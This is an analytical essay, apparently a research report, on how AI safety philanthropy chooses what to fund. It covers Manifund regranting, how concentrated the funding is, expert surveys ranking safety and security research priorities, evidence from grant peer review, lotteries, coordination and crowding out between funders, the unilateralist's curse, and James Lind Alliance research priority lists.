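This view is better judged by whether regrantors fund different things from everybody else. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists all 331 grants, which 22 regrantors made to 201 projects. Some are unusual. In the year from spring 2025, two regrantors put $100,000 into developing a feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI, and one of them and a third regrantor gave $10,000 towards an AI safety musical. The largest supporter of a blogging fellowship gave it $60,000 because the usual funders had missed it.

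Just eight of the funded projects received over half of the roughly $2 million given that year. Forethought, which studies how the world might manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors. Lightcone Infrastructure got $135,000 from four regrantors, two of whom said it has trouble getting money from the usual sources.

### One large funder and a small circle of advisers

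The obvious objection is that AI safety has few independent funders. Based on the figures in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient provided about 74% of the philanthropic money in 2025 and should provide about 57% in 2026. Economists measure concentration by summing the squares of funders' shares. By that measure, the field was as concentrated in 2025 as one with 1.8 funders of equal size, and in 2026 it should be as concentrated as one with 2.6. Concentration is therefore falling, if the guesses for Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation are roughly right. The figures leave out governments and AI companies.

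*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a forum post about concentrated funding, argues that the size of grantmakers and how far recipients depend on them matter more than how many there are. According to the post, Coefficient gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder, so an organisation that has received five small grants may still have to close if Coefficient turns it down.

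The smaller funders also share people. One Lightspeed evaluator judged applications by the standard he had used at two other funds. The first ten people that Manifund named as regrantors for 2025 included staff of Google DeepMind, of METR, which tests AI models, and of Longview, itself a large funder. Another came from Apollo Research, which had received $335,000 from regrantors in 2023. One regrantor who supported Lightcone disclosed that her employer was working with it on new projects. Such connections are hard to avoid because the field has few experts who can judge applications, but they mean that regrantors often know the same people and hear about the same projects.

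Opinions also spread through these connections. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* discusses the research agenda behind Timaeus. Its writer felt poorly placed to judge whether the agenda would succeed and gave weight to endorsements from two respected researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth. The review also describes early regrants as a strong signal to other funders. If those funders rely on the signal, several grants to one group may rest largely on two people's opinions.

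A funding programme can have several independent decision-makers but rely mainly on one donor. Several people chose grants in Manifund's first regranting round, but most of the budget was $1.5 million from a single anonymous donor, as Manifund explained at the time. If that donor had withdrawn, all the regrantors would have had to stop. The Alignment Project has the opposite arrangement, with many sources of money and one selection process. It would probably survive the loss of a backer, but if its reviewers disliked an idea, nobody else there could choose to fund it.

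Supporters of independent funding can reply that their argument still holds, though less strongly, when funders' judgements overlap. If three of the six funders in the earlier example follow the same adviser, there are still four separate judgements, and the chance of noticing the unusual project is 59%. Even with two judgements, the chance is 36%, nearly double the 20% with one. Funders can also agree without copying each other. Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all support FAR.AI, and the simplest explanation may be that each thinks FAR.AI does good work.

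The reply is strongest for small projects. A regrantor with $100,000 can fund a new approach for its first six months. Timaeus grew from a start like this, but it needed Coefficient's money for the next step, which few other funders could have paid for. Independent donors can therefore start more approaches than they can afford to expand, and a rival approach that Coefficient dislikes may never get enough money to find out whether it works.

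Coefficient could delegate more of its money. It already sends much of its global health budget through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which has directed about $1 billion of it. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* doesn't count this as a real counterweight and suggests GiveWell could be seen as an extension of Coefficient. That seems a little too strong if GiveWell makes its own judgements, but Coefficient can still end the arrangement.

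New donors would provide money that Coefficient doesn't control. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and it wants them to fund part of their own regranting budgets now that some can sell their shares. This would also give more of the decisions to people who have worked for the companies whose risks they are trying to reduce.

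## Whether experts agree on rankings, and whether rankings predict results

Every way of choosing among measures requires somebody to judge which ones are better. A funder working down a list needs a judgement on every measure, and a funder who backs rival approaches still has to estimate how promising each one is. Experts may disagree so much that another panel would have ranked the measures differently, or they may agree and all be wrong.

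Three recent studies report how AI experts rank research areas, security projects and risks, and show roughly how much the experts agree. Nobody appears to have checked whether expert rankings in AI predicted results, so the evidence on that question comes from science funding, where agencies can compare decades of review scores with what researchers later published.

### What AI experts put first

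*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers about 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, 53 answered. Each respondent chose fields they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. *Importance* was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. *Tractability* was how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

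| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
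| Testing models' hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The respondents generally preferred testing and monitoring to theory. Mathematical work on how neural networks learn came at the bottom.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, published in July, covered a narrower field but included policy. They interviewed five experts, drew up about 60 possible projects, and invited 14 people from industry, government and civil society to a workshop. The participants added ideas and then rated the importance of each project on a merged list of 68. Seven more experts judged how much effort each would take. The paper presents two top tens:

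| | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Public hub of security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information on threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier simulated attacks |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing, which protects a model while it runs | Risk management framework for AI agents |
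| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | Study of how AI could attack the systems that host it |
| 6 | Public-private security partnerships | Sharing information on threats and incidents |
| 7 | Auditing protocols | Security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for trained models | Analysis of AI's effects on society |
| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | Standard terminology |
| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | Government background checks for staff |

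*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranked risks instead of measures. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study took place in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years. The top level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

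Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. These five scores are within 0.05 points of each other, so their order means very little.

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts for a second estimate, assuming that companies and governments made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition fell from about 17% to 7%, and the chance of one from dangerous capabilities fell from about 22% to 12%. These falls don't measure the benefit of a funder's spending, because the experts didn't price any measures or say which would work. Saeri and colleagues add that large risks have more room to fall, and that different experts may have imagined different policies.

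### How firmly the ratings fix the order

Three people rated the importance of the area that ranked first in the O'Brien survey, and all of them gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have ranked sixth.

Rankings are uncertain even for the areas with the most raters. Sixteen people rated the detection of models' hidden abilities, which ranked sixth with a score of 18.59, and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other area. Even so, if their ratings are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, which would cover any rank from about second to sixteenth.

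Different people also rated different fields, so a field with generous raters would rank higher. Comparisons within a field are more reliable. For example, ten people rated each of two methods for supervising advanced models, and many of them probably rated both. Debate, in which models argue and a human judges, scored 14.35, while training models on feedback from other AI systems scored 8.68. A few stray ratings are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

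O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas, including everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, because too few people had rated them. One of the 29 was auditing, which did very well in the security study. Readers of the survey could easily mistake auditing's absence for a low ranking.

In the security study, a single rating could count for even more. Gekker and colleagues converted the importance marks from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points, to match the wording of the guide they gave to raters. If ten people all give a project a 4, it averages 10 points. If eight people give another project a 3 and two give it a 5, it averages 20.8 points, although its average mark is only 3.4. The conversion favours projects that a few people consider vital, which is reasonable if a 5 means ten times as much as a 4.

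There were at most 14 raters, so one rater changing a score from 4 to 5 would raise a project's average by at least 6.4 points. That would have lifted secure code from fifth place to first. The standard error of each project's average is about 12 points, roughly the gap between first and tenth place. The raters also disagreed more than usual about the deterrence strategy, which came first.

### Why importance and cost-effectiveness give different lists

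Gekker and colleagues calculated cost-effectiveness as

importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Effort includes organisational difficulty as well as money. Two researchers counted existing efforts from public sources. The formula assumes that everyone working on a problem contributes equally, so a project with nine existing efforts gets a tenth of the score it would get with none.

The deterrence strategy scored 46.89 for importance but only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness, while the resource hub scored 8.75 and 2.29. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which represents cost and is about 260 for the strategy and 4 for the hub. The strategy's importance score was over five times the hub's, but its cost in the formula was nearly 70 times as high.

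Information sharing and the risk framework for AI agents appear on both the published importance list and the published cost-effectiveness list, but only because three projects were merged after scoring. Information sharing combines two projects that scored high for importance and one that scored high for cost-effectiveness. The merger freed a place on the importance list for the risk framework, which had been eleventh. On the original scores, auditing protocols was the only project in both top tens, ranking eighth for importance and second for cost-effectiveness, but the published cost-effectiveness list omits it.

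Two lists of ten picked at random from 68 projects would share about 1.5 projects on average, so being among the most important projects gave a project no better chance than usual of being among the most cost-effective. This happened because the denominator of the cost-effectiveness formula varied far more than importance did. Among the 20 projects with published scores, the denominator varied more than 400-fold and importance about fivefold. The cost-effectiveness list therefore consists mostly of projects that are easy or neglected, which may be what a small organisation wants. But a government that could set a deterrence policy shouldn't build a website instead just because the website scored better.

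The $10 million in O'Brien's tractability question has a similar effect. Controlling who can access a model's inner workings tied for the third-highest importance score, at 4.75, but came 44th overall because few respondents thought $10 million would achieve much. Asking what $100 million could do would have been more useful for a funder as large as Coefficient Giving.

### Where experts agree

The two lists of measures are consistent on some broad judgements. In O'Brien's survey, confidential computing scored 4.57 for importance but 3.43 for tractability. In the security study, it ranked fourth for importance but had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 published projects. Both groups also thought that protecting trained models from theft was important but difficult. The studies weren't fully independent, since Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave feedback on the survey and co-wrote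 the security paper. Still, they used different questions and formulas, so the agreement is encouraging.

Experts also seem to agree more about extreme cases than about moderate ones. Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable various groups, such as AI developers and members of the public, were to each risk. They counted a consensus when more than 60% of experts chose the median rating and at least 90% were within a point of it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain some of the difference, because experts with different ideas of very high vulnerability all have to choose the same top rating.

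Experts agreed much less when each had to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Only 27% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if everyone had picked at random. The order also changed, with overreliance on AI ranking eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

The panel may also share a bias. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. A larger panel of the same sort of people would not correct this bias.

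### Commercial interests

People who know enough to rank security projects often sell security services. *AI Security Priorities* has 12 authors, three of whom, Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, which tests and audits the security of AI systems for companies and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded it and own shares. The paper discloses that several recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services, including those on simulated attacks, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop. A fourth author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring AI agents and could benefit from the recommendations about them.

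RAND, whose staff co-wrote the paper, sent it to independent reviewers with no financial interest in the organisations affected. The reviewers read the disclosures, then assessed whether the method could systematically favour the authors with conflicts of interest and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

This review should have caught an obviously slanted method. Small choices, such as which workshop ideas to merge or what counts as an existing effort, are harder to check. Counting one existing effort instead of none halves a project's estimated cost-effectiveness. The paper's disclosures at least let readers look for bias in these choices. Because O'Brien's survey was anonymous, readers can't tell how far respondents favoured their own research areas.

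### One institute, two very different recommendations

Grant recommendations might be a better guide to disagreement than survey answers, because money depends on them. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the main group of evaluators recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the group working on freedom recommended $1,561,000, about 34 times as much.

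Evaluators with the same opinion of the institute could have produced a gap like this, because in the S-Process, what each evaluator gives depends on what others have already given. Suppose two evaluators both value the institute's first $1.6 million at 10 points per dollar. One likes another project more and spends her early turns on that. By the time she finishes, the other has given the institute all the money it can use, so she gives it nothing. The published table would show $1.6 million from one evaluator and zero from the other.

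The groups also had different aims and budgets. Two of the six evaluators in the main group, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, ran the institute. If they did not help judge it, the $46,000 reflects only the views of the other four.

Similar amounts don't prove agreement either. The main group recommended $477,000 for Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, and the freedom group recommended $441,000. Each group may have stopped at its amount because it found something better to fund.

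At least two evaluators publicly disowned the table's $667,000 recommendation for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, which is a clearer sign of disagreement. Only one other entry drew a public objection. Researchers could measure disagreement properly by comparing the values that evaluators gave the same applications before any discussion. The fund lets evaluators publish their first and final versions, so this would be possible if enough of them agreed to do so.

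### How much grant reviewers agree

Research agencies have studied this question for much longer. They often measure agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 0 when two reviewers' scores for the same proposal are no more alike than scores for different proposals, and 1 when reviewers always agree. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 across six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund.

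Pier and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated the review panels of the US National Institutes of Health and asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications for cancer research. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no more alike than two scores for different ones. But the agency had eventually funded all 25, so the sample included no really poor applications, on which reviewers might have agreed more.

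*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie research fellowships agreed closely, both before and after discussion. The study suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. If so, the agreement may be of limited use to a funder, because scoring nearly every proposal highly does not show which ones are best. The study also cites earlier research in which panel discussions reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. The same could be true of the later rounds of a Delphi study.

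Agreement also depends on where the funder sets the funding line. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* used a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with a hypothetical funding line at 2. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the best, even though their scores were further apart for the weaker ones. This can happen because scores of 3 and 4 both mean rejection, while 1.8 and 2.1 fall on opposite sides of the line. Choosing reviewers with more expertise didn't improve agreement.

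There is also no obvious way to choose reviewers who will agree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors it examined, including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, had small effects. Some disagreement is also useful. *Registered report protocol* points out that reviewers with different expertise may notice different things about a proposal.

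Most of these results make sense if reviewers can recognise large differences in quality but not small ones. Suppose each score is the proposal's true quality plus a random error. If the intraclass correlation is *r*, and *n* reviewers score each proposal, the chance that the better of two proposals gets the higher average score is

*Φ(d ÷ √(2(1 − r) ÷ (rn)))*,

where *d* is the difference in quality, measured in standard deviations, and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. With *r* at 0.3, the chances are:

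| Reviewers per proposal | Large difference (*d* = 2) | Small difference (*d* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 54% |
| 3 | 95% | 56% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 62% |

Three reviewers can usually tell a good proposal from a poor one, but they do little better than chance when two proposals are close. To rank a close pair correctly nine times out of ten, a funder would need about 190 reviewers for each proposal, several times the number of grantmakers in all of AI safety.

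Adding reviewers also removes only random errors. If everyone wrongly believes that a method will work on more capable models, 190 reviewers will all make the same mistake.

### Whether scores predict results

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, found that review scores helped predict the results of research grants. They studied more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. After they controlled for the applicant's record, a score one standard deviation worse was still associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents.

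Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed these data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because success rates had often fallen to around 10% and funders were mostly choosing among very good applications. Within this group, the scores poorly predicted which grants would be more productive.

Both findings can be right, because Li and Agha compared grants across a wider range of scores, while Fang and colleagues compared grants with similarly high scores. A funder that can support half its applicants could therefore rely on scores more than a funder that can support a tenth of them.

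Like most research on this question, neither study shows what rejected applicants would have achieved with the money. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* started with 2,063 biomedical applications but could use results from only the 227 that received funding. These comparisons therefore can't show whether reviewers rejected brilliant projects or correctly rejected many hopeless ones.

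A literature review cited in *Registered report protocol* calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". AI experts probably have a harder task, because they have to predict how measures would affect a disaster that has never happened.

### Partial lotteries

Some research funders have responded by leaving close decisions to chance. In a *partial lottery*, reviewers reject weak proposals and may choose a few outstanding ones to fund, and the funder draws lots among the rest. For example, the Alignment Project could have funded the best 40 of its 101 shortlisted applications, chosen 20 more by lot from the next 40, and rejected the last 21.

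Drawing lots sacrifices little quality when the scores barely distinguish the proposals. In the example with three reviewers and a small difference, following the scores picks the better proposal 56% of the time instead of 50%, and raises quality by an average of about one-hundredth of a standard deviation. Drawing lots avoids long arguments over near-ties and gives reviewers less opportunity to favour familiar people and ideas.

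The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. Reviewers decide only whether a proposal qualifies. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu and colleagues, 2020) surveyed applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted a lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% supported one for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their application.

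The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began a trial of partial lotteries for small grants in 2022 and has reported more diverse winners. The results are encouraging on fairness and acceptance, but they don't show whether projects chosen by lot produce better or worse research.

In AI safety, partial lotteries would suit small grants best. A funder choosing among 80 similar requests for $20,000 could draw lots without much risk, provided it screened out harmful projects and allowed one entry per applicant. Choosing the next $160 million organisation this way would be reckless, because a funder can investigate a few large candidates far more thoroughly than any panel does. A lottery would also make no use of what a regrantor has learned from working with an applicant for years.

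### A test for AI rankings

Based on current evidence, a funder can use expert rankings to sort AI measures into three broad groups: those clearly worth funding, those clearly not, and a large group in between. The evidence doesn't justify funding the tenth measure and refusing the eleventh only because of their ranks. This is a problem for funders who use a single list, because the cutoff will often fall in the middle group, where the order is least reliable.

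A funder could test agreement fairly cheaply by giving the same 60 proposals to two panels that had no contact with each other. If the panels chose their top tens at random, they would share fewer than two proposals on average. If they shared seven or eight, that would show that experts largely agree on which proposals are best. The funder could also check whether the panels put the middle 30 in a similar order.

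Testing whether rankings predict results would take longer. The funder would record every score and each applicant's goals before making any grants. It would fund the top-scoring proposals, choose among the middle group by lottery, and make a few small grants to proposals that reviewers had ranked low. After two or three years, assessors who hadn't seen the scores would check what each project had achieved, for example whether other researchers had reproduced its findings or a company had adopted its method. If the higher-scoring projects in the middle group did no better than the others, the scores had not predicted results within that group. The grants to low-ranked proposals would show whether reviewers can at least separate the top from the bottom.

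This would test whether experts can pick projects that achieve their goals, but not whether achieving those goals makes a disaster less likely. The assessors could share the reviewers' mistakes about that.

The number of grants needed to test whether scores predict results depends on how strong the relationship is. By the usual statistical standards, about 30 grants would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.5, but detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take nearly 200. The Alignment Project's first 60 projects could therefore reveal only a fairly strong relationship. The 189 grants from Coefficient's AI fund in 2025 would nearly be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2, if the fund's staff had scored them all in advance.

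## What happens when funders share a list but not a budget

Even if experts could rank projects reliably and every funder accepted the same list, funders could still waste much of their money because none of them would know what the others were about to fund.

Take two foundations, North and South, with one grant each to make. Project P is worth 10 if one of them funds it, and project Q is worth 6. A second grant to the same project adds only 2. The total good depends on both choices:

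| | South funds P | South funds Q |
|---|---|---|
| North funds P | 12 | 16 |
| North funds Q | 16 | 8 |

If both follow the list, both pick P and achieve a total of 12. If South learns that North has chosen P, it can work out that its own grant would add 2 at P and 6 at Q. It then picks Q, which brings the total to 16 without either foundation changing its mind about which project is better.

If neither funder can see the other's choice and both use the same rule, their best rule is for each to pick P with probability two-thirds. This averages 13.3 rather than 16, because both still pick P in four cases out of nine and both pick Q in one.

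The foundations lack a record of who has funded what. It would also have to include grants that funders are about to make, since a register of last year's payments won't help two foundations that decide in the same week. The record is worth having only when returns to additional grants fall quickly. If a second grant added 7 to P, both foundations would be right to follow the list and fund P.

### Waiting for somebody else to pay

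North and South cared only about the total, so neither minded who paid for P. Real funders also have favourites of their own, so they would rather somebody else paid for P. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, donors who feel they are paying more than their fair share also tend to scale back their ambitions, and often leave more to relatives than they had intended. Lightcone Commons offers no measurements, and it benefits if the problem looks serious because it charges a fee for helping funders split bills.

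A small model shows how bad waiting could get. Each funder values P at 10, whoever pays for it, and has a favourite project worth 6 that nobody else would fund. A funder that pays for P gets 10. A funder that waits gets 16 if somebody else pays and 6 if nobody does. If *n* identical funders can't talk to each other, they settle where paying and waiting are equally attractive. Let *q* be the chance that any one of them waits. Then

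10 = 6 + 10 × (1 − *qⁿ⁻¹*),

so *qⁿ⁻¹* = 0.6, and the chance that nobody pays is *qⁿ*. With two funders this is 36%. With six it is 54%, because each has more people to rely on. Everybody in the model agrees that P is the better project, and more than half the time it gets nothing.

AI safety funders do talk to each other, so the true figure should be lower, but it would be hard to measure. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, describe a meeting of 16 organisations that fund research on childhood cancer, held after patients, families and clinicians had agreed a list of priorities. What the funders thought they should fund largely matched what they thought they were already funding. Bish and colleagues wondered whether the funders assumed that others were paying for the rest of the list or thought it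 less important. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations only by telling a funder that nobody else would pay for a project and seeing whether the funder then paid for it.

Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons on the condition that others gave as much. This made waiting riskier, because if a donor held back, the round could lose Tallinn's money as well as theirs. The condition works only if other donors believe he would keep his money if they didn't match it, and if he did keep it, good projects would lose that funding.

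### When one grant replaces another

Economists call it *crowding out* when one funder's grant leads another to give less to the same project. Suppose South planned to give P $80,000, but North gives P $100,000 and South cuts its grant to $30,000 in response. North's grant has crowded out $50,000, half of its own value, so P has only $50,000 more than it would have had without North.

How much this matters depends on what South does with the money it saved. If a dollar does 10 points of good at P and 6 at South's next choice, North's $100,000 has produced 500,000 points at P and 300,000 elsewhere. In general, if a share *c* of a grant crowds out other money, each dollar of the grant is worth

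(1 − *c*)*m* + *cm′*,

where *m* is the value of a dollar to the project and *m′* its value wherever the displaced money goes. North's dollars are worth 8 points each, when it may have thought they were worth 10. If South gives the $50,000 to nobody, they are worth 5.

Crowding out can also be what everyone wants. In the first example, South saw North's grant to P and moved its money to Q. North had crowded South out of P completely, and the total rose from 12 to 16. Crowding out is wasteful when the displaced money goes to something much worse or leaves philanthropy.

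Economists have mostly studied crowding out by measuring how private donations to a charity change when a government gives it a grant. Their estimates would be a poor guide to how AI safety funders respond to each other. Many people who donate to a large charity never hear about its government grants, while AI safety has a few professional funders who read each other's announcements. A charity with a new government grant may also put less effort into fundraising, which lowers donations even if no donor has reacted to the grant.

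Shared funding rounds could supply better evidence. On Lightcone Commons, funders can revise their plans after seeing one another's, so a researcher with access to each version could work out how much the others cut for every dollar that one funder added. Some of those cuts would come from the platform's own rule, though, which automatically reduces existing funders' shares of a project's cost when a new funder wants to support it. The study would also have to look for the opposite effect, because an early grant can lead other funders to give more.

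Lightcone Commons also deliberately uses crowding out. Funders can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $40,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the person's budget and the project receives the remaining $30,000. Paying early therefore costs nothing if the project is also judged good in the next round. If the project is turned down, the early funder normally bears the cost, although the platform encourages partial refunds for near misses.

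### The unilateralist's curse

When funders act independently, one of them can also pay for a project that most of the others think is harmful. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study situations in which any member of a group can go ahead with a project that affects everybody. They assume that all the members mean well, but some will overestimate the project's value, and a single member with a high enough estimate can act. The group therefore goes ahead too often, which they call the *unilateralist's curse*.

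In their model, a project has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does harm. Each of *N* funders sees *V* plus a random error of their own. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one funder mistakes a harmful project for a good one is

1 − *F*(−*V*)*ᴺ*.

With normally distributed errors, and *V* measured in standard deviations of the error, this gives:

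| Funders | Harmful project (*V* = −1) | Very harmful project (*V* = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |

Variety among funders also has a drawback. Funders who share advisers make fewer independent mistakes, so the curse affects them less, but they also benefit less from there being several of them.

A funder who knows about the curse can allow for it by raising their bar. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high the bar should be if projects are as likely to be harmful as good. A funder acting alone should support anything with an estimated value above zero, but each of two funders should require 0.54, and each of four should require 1. With four funders, raising the bar from zero to 1 cuts the chance that a project with a true value of −1 gets funded from 50% to 9%, while a project with a true value of +1 still gets funded 94% of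 the time. Most AI safety proposals probably do some good, in which case the right bar would be lower.

Funders could also vote. If five funders agreed to follow the majority, the chance of funding the project worth −1 would fall from 58% to 3%, and a project worth +1 would be funded 97% of the time. But voting would usually reject the odd but good project from the argument for variety, whose value each funder has a 20% chance of seeing. Its chance of being funded is 67% if the five funders act separately and 6% if they vote. Funders therefore have reason to vote on projects that could do real damage, such as a political campaign that might turn legislators against AI safety, and to decide separately on projects that are merely odd.

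A veto for every funder would only reverse the error: four funders would block a project worth +1 half the time.

Bostrom and colleagues support the model with historical cases. Many people could have introduced English rabbits to Australia but hadn't when Thomas Austin, a landowner there, released a dozen or two in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Scientists have sometimes avoided the problem by agreeing to hold back. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause ended the following February, when scientists at a conference agreed on guidelines.

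These cases show that the curse can happen, but not how often it does. Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past.

There is very little evidence about the curse among AI safety funders. In November 2026, Young asked in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* which of the FTX Future Fund's grants had done the most harm. The fund had let many people make grants on their own judgement, so the curse was likely to appear there. Austin Chen replied that he thought the major errors were in leaving good things unfunded. Nobody in the short exchange named a harmful grant. But Chen runs a regranting platform, and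 Young had reminded people that they were writing in public, so participants may have withheld the worst examples.

### The James Lind Alliance's top tens

British health research is a good test of ranked lists without a budget. Since 2003 the James Lind Alliance has helped partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten questions about a condition that they most want researchers to answer. Each partnership gathers questions through a survey, combines them into 40 to 70 questions, cuts these to 20 or 30 with a second survey, and ranks the top ten at a workshop. It then publishes the list and tries to interest funders in it.

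The lists address a mismatch between the research that patients and clinicians want and the research that gets done. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* cites a report from 2000 on arthritis of the knee, which found that patients and clinicians had little enthusiasm for drug trials, though these made up the vast majority of published treatment studies.

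Tatum's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research* followed up 525 questions from the lists and found that 17% had led to funded research, or about 1.7 questions per list. 45% had led to either funded research or another step, such as a funder's brief for a future study. Higher-ranked questions were more likely to get funding. So were those that specified the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome to measure, perhaps because a researcher can turn such a question into a trial with little extra work.

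The result about rank is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that funders followed the lists. They may have liked the same questions for their own reasons. Nobody knows what share of the 525 would have received money without the lists.

For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020), Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships. They heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a listed priority, or dropped a topic because it wasn't on a list. Researchers mostly cited the lists to strengthen the case for studies they already wanted to do. Some interviewees worried that applicants would claim that a favourite idea fit a broadly worded priority.

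Funders told Staley and colleagues that a top ten was one influence among many. None of the charities in the study had decided to fund only listed priorities. One funder said it was sometimes a question of who should pay for a piece of research, "and often that's not us". This may be an example of the waiting problem, or the research may have been outside the funder's remit.

Money didn't always help either. Some funders invited proposals on listed topics and got a poor response because too few researchers had the skills or the interest. In one case, a funder wrote its call without consulting the partnership and worded it so badly that nobody could design a study to fit it. More funders would have made little difference in these cases.

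To see where the money went, Bish and colleagues matched 452 grants for childhood cancer research, worth nearly £113 million, to the 23 priorities that had reached the final workshop. Of the 30 funders, 29 had paid for work on finding effective and kinder treatments, and £94.2 million went to studies that addressed this at least in part. Five priorities received no funding, including the one children had ranked first, which was making hospital a better experience with improvements such as better food and open visiting.

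"Effective and kinder treatments" covers every childhood cancer and every kind of therapy, and it included 365 separate studies. That was probably broad enough for most of the 29 foundations to fund different work, unlike a case where they all chose P. The study also can't show whether the list changed anything, because it counted grants from January 2020, and the partnership only began asking people for their questions that year.

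Palliative care has a longer record. Crooks and Best (2023) matched grants that started between January 2015 and October 2022 to a list of the top 11 priorities for end-of-life care. Bish and colleagues report that some of the priorities had gained funding since an earlier count, but the top priority, care outside working hours, ranked ninth of the 11 for direct funding.

A list is more likely to be acted on when the people who write it also control research or money. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* describes a network of emergency doctors and researchers that set priorities in 2015 and organised studies around them. It reports that researchers have now addressed most of the original questions. The network is judging its own work, and it had chosen questions its members were ready to study, so it isn't fair to compare its record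 with that of the Alliance's patients.

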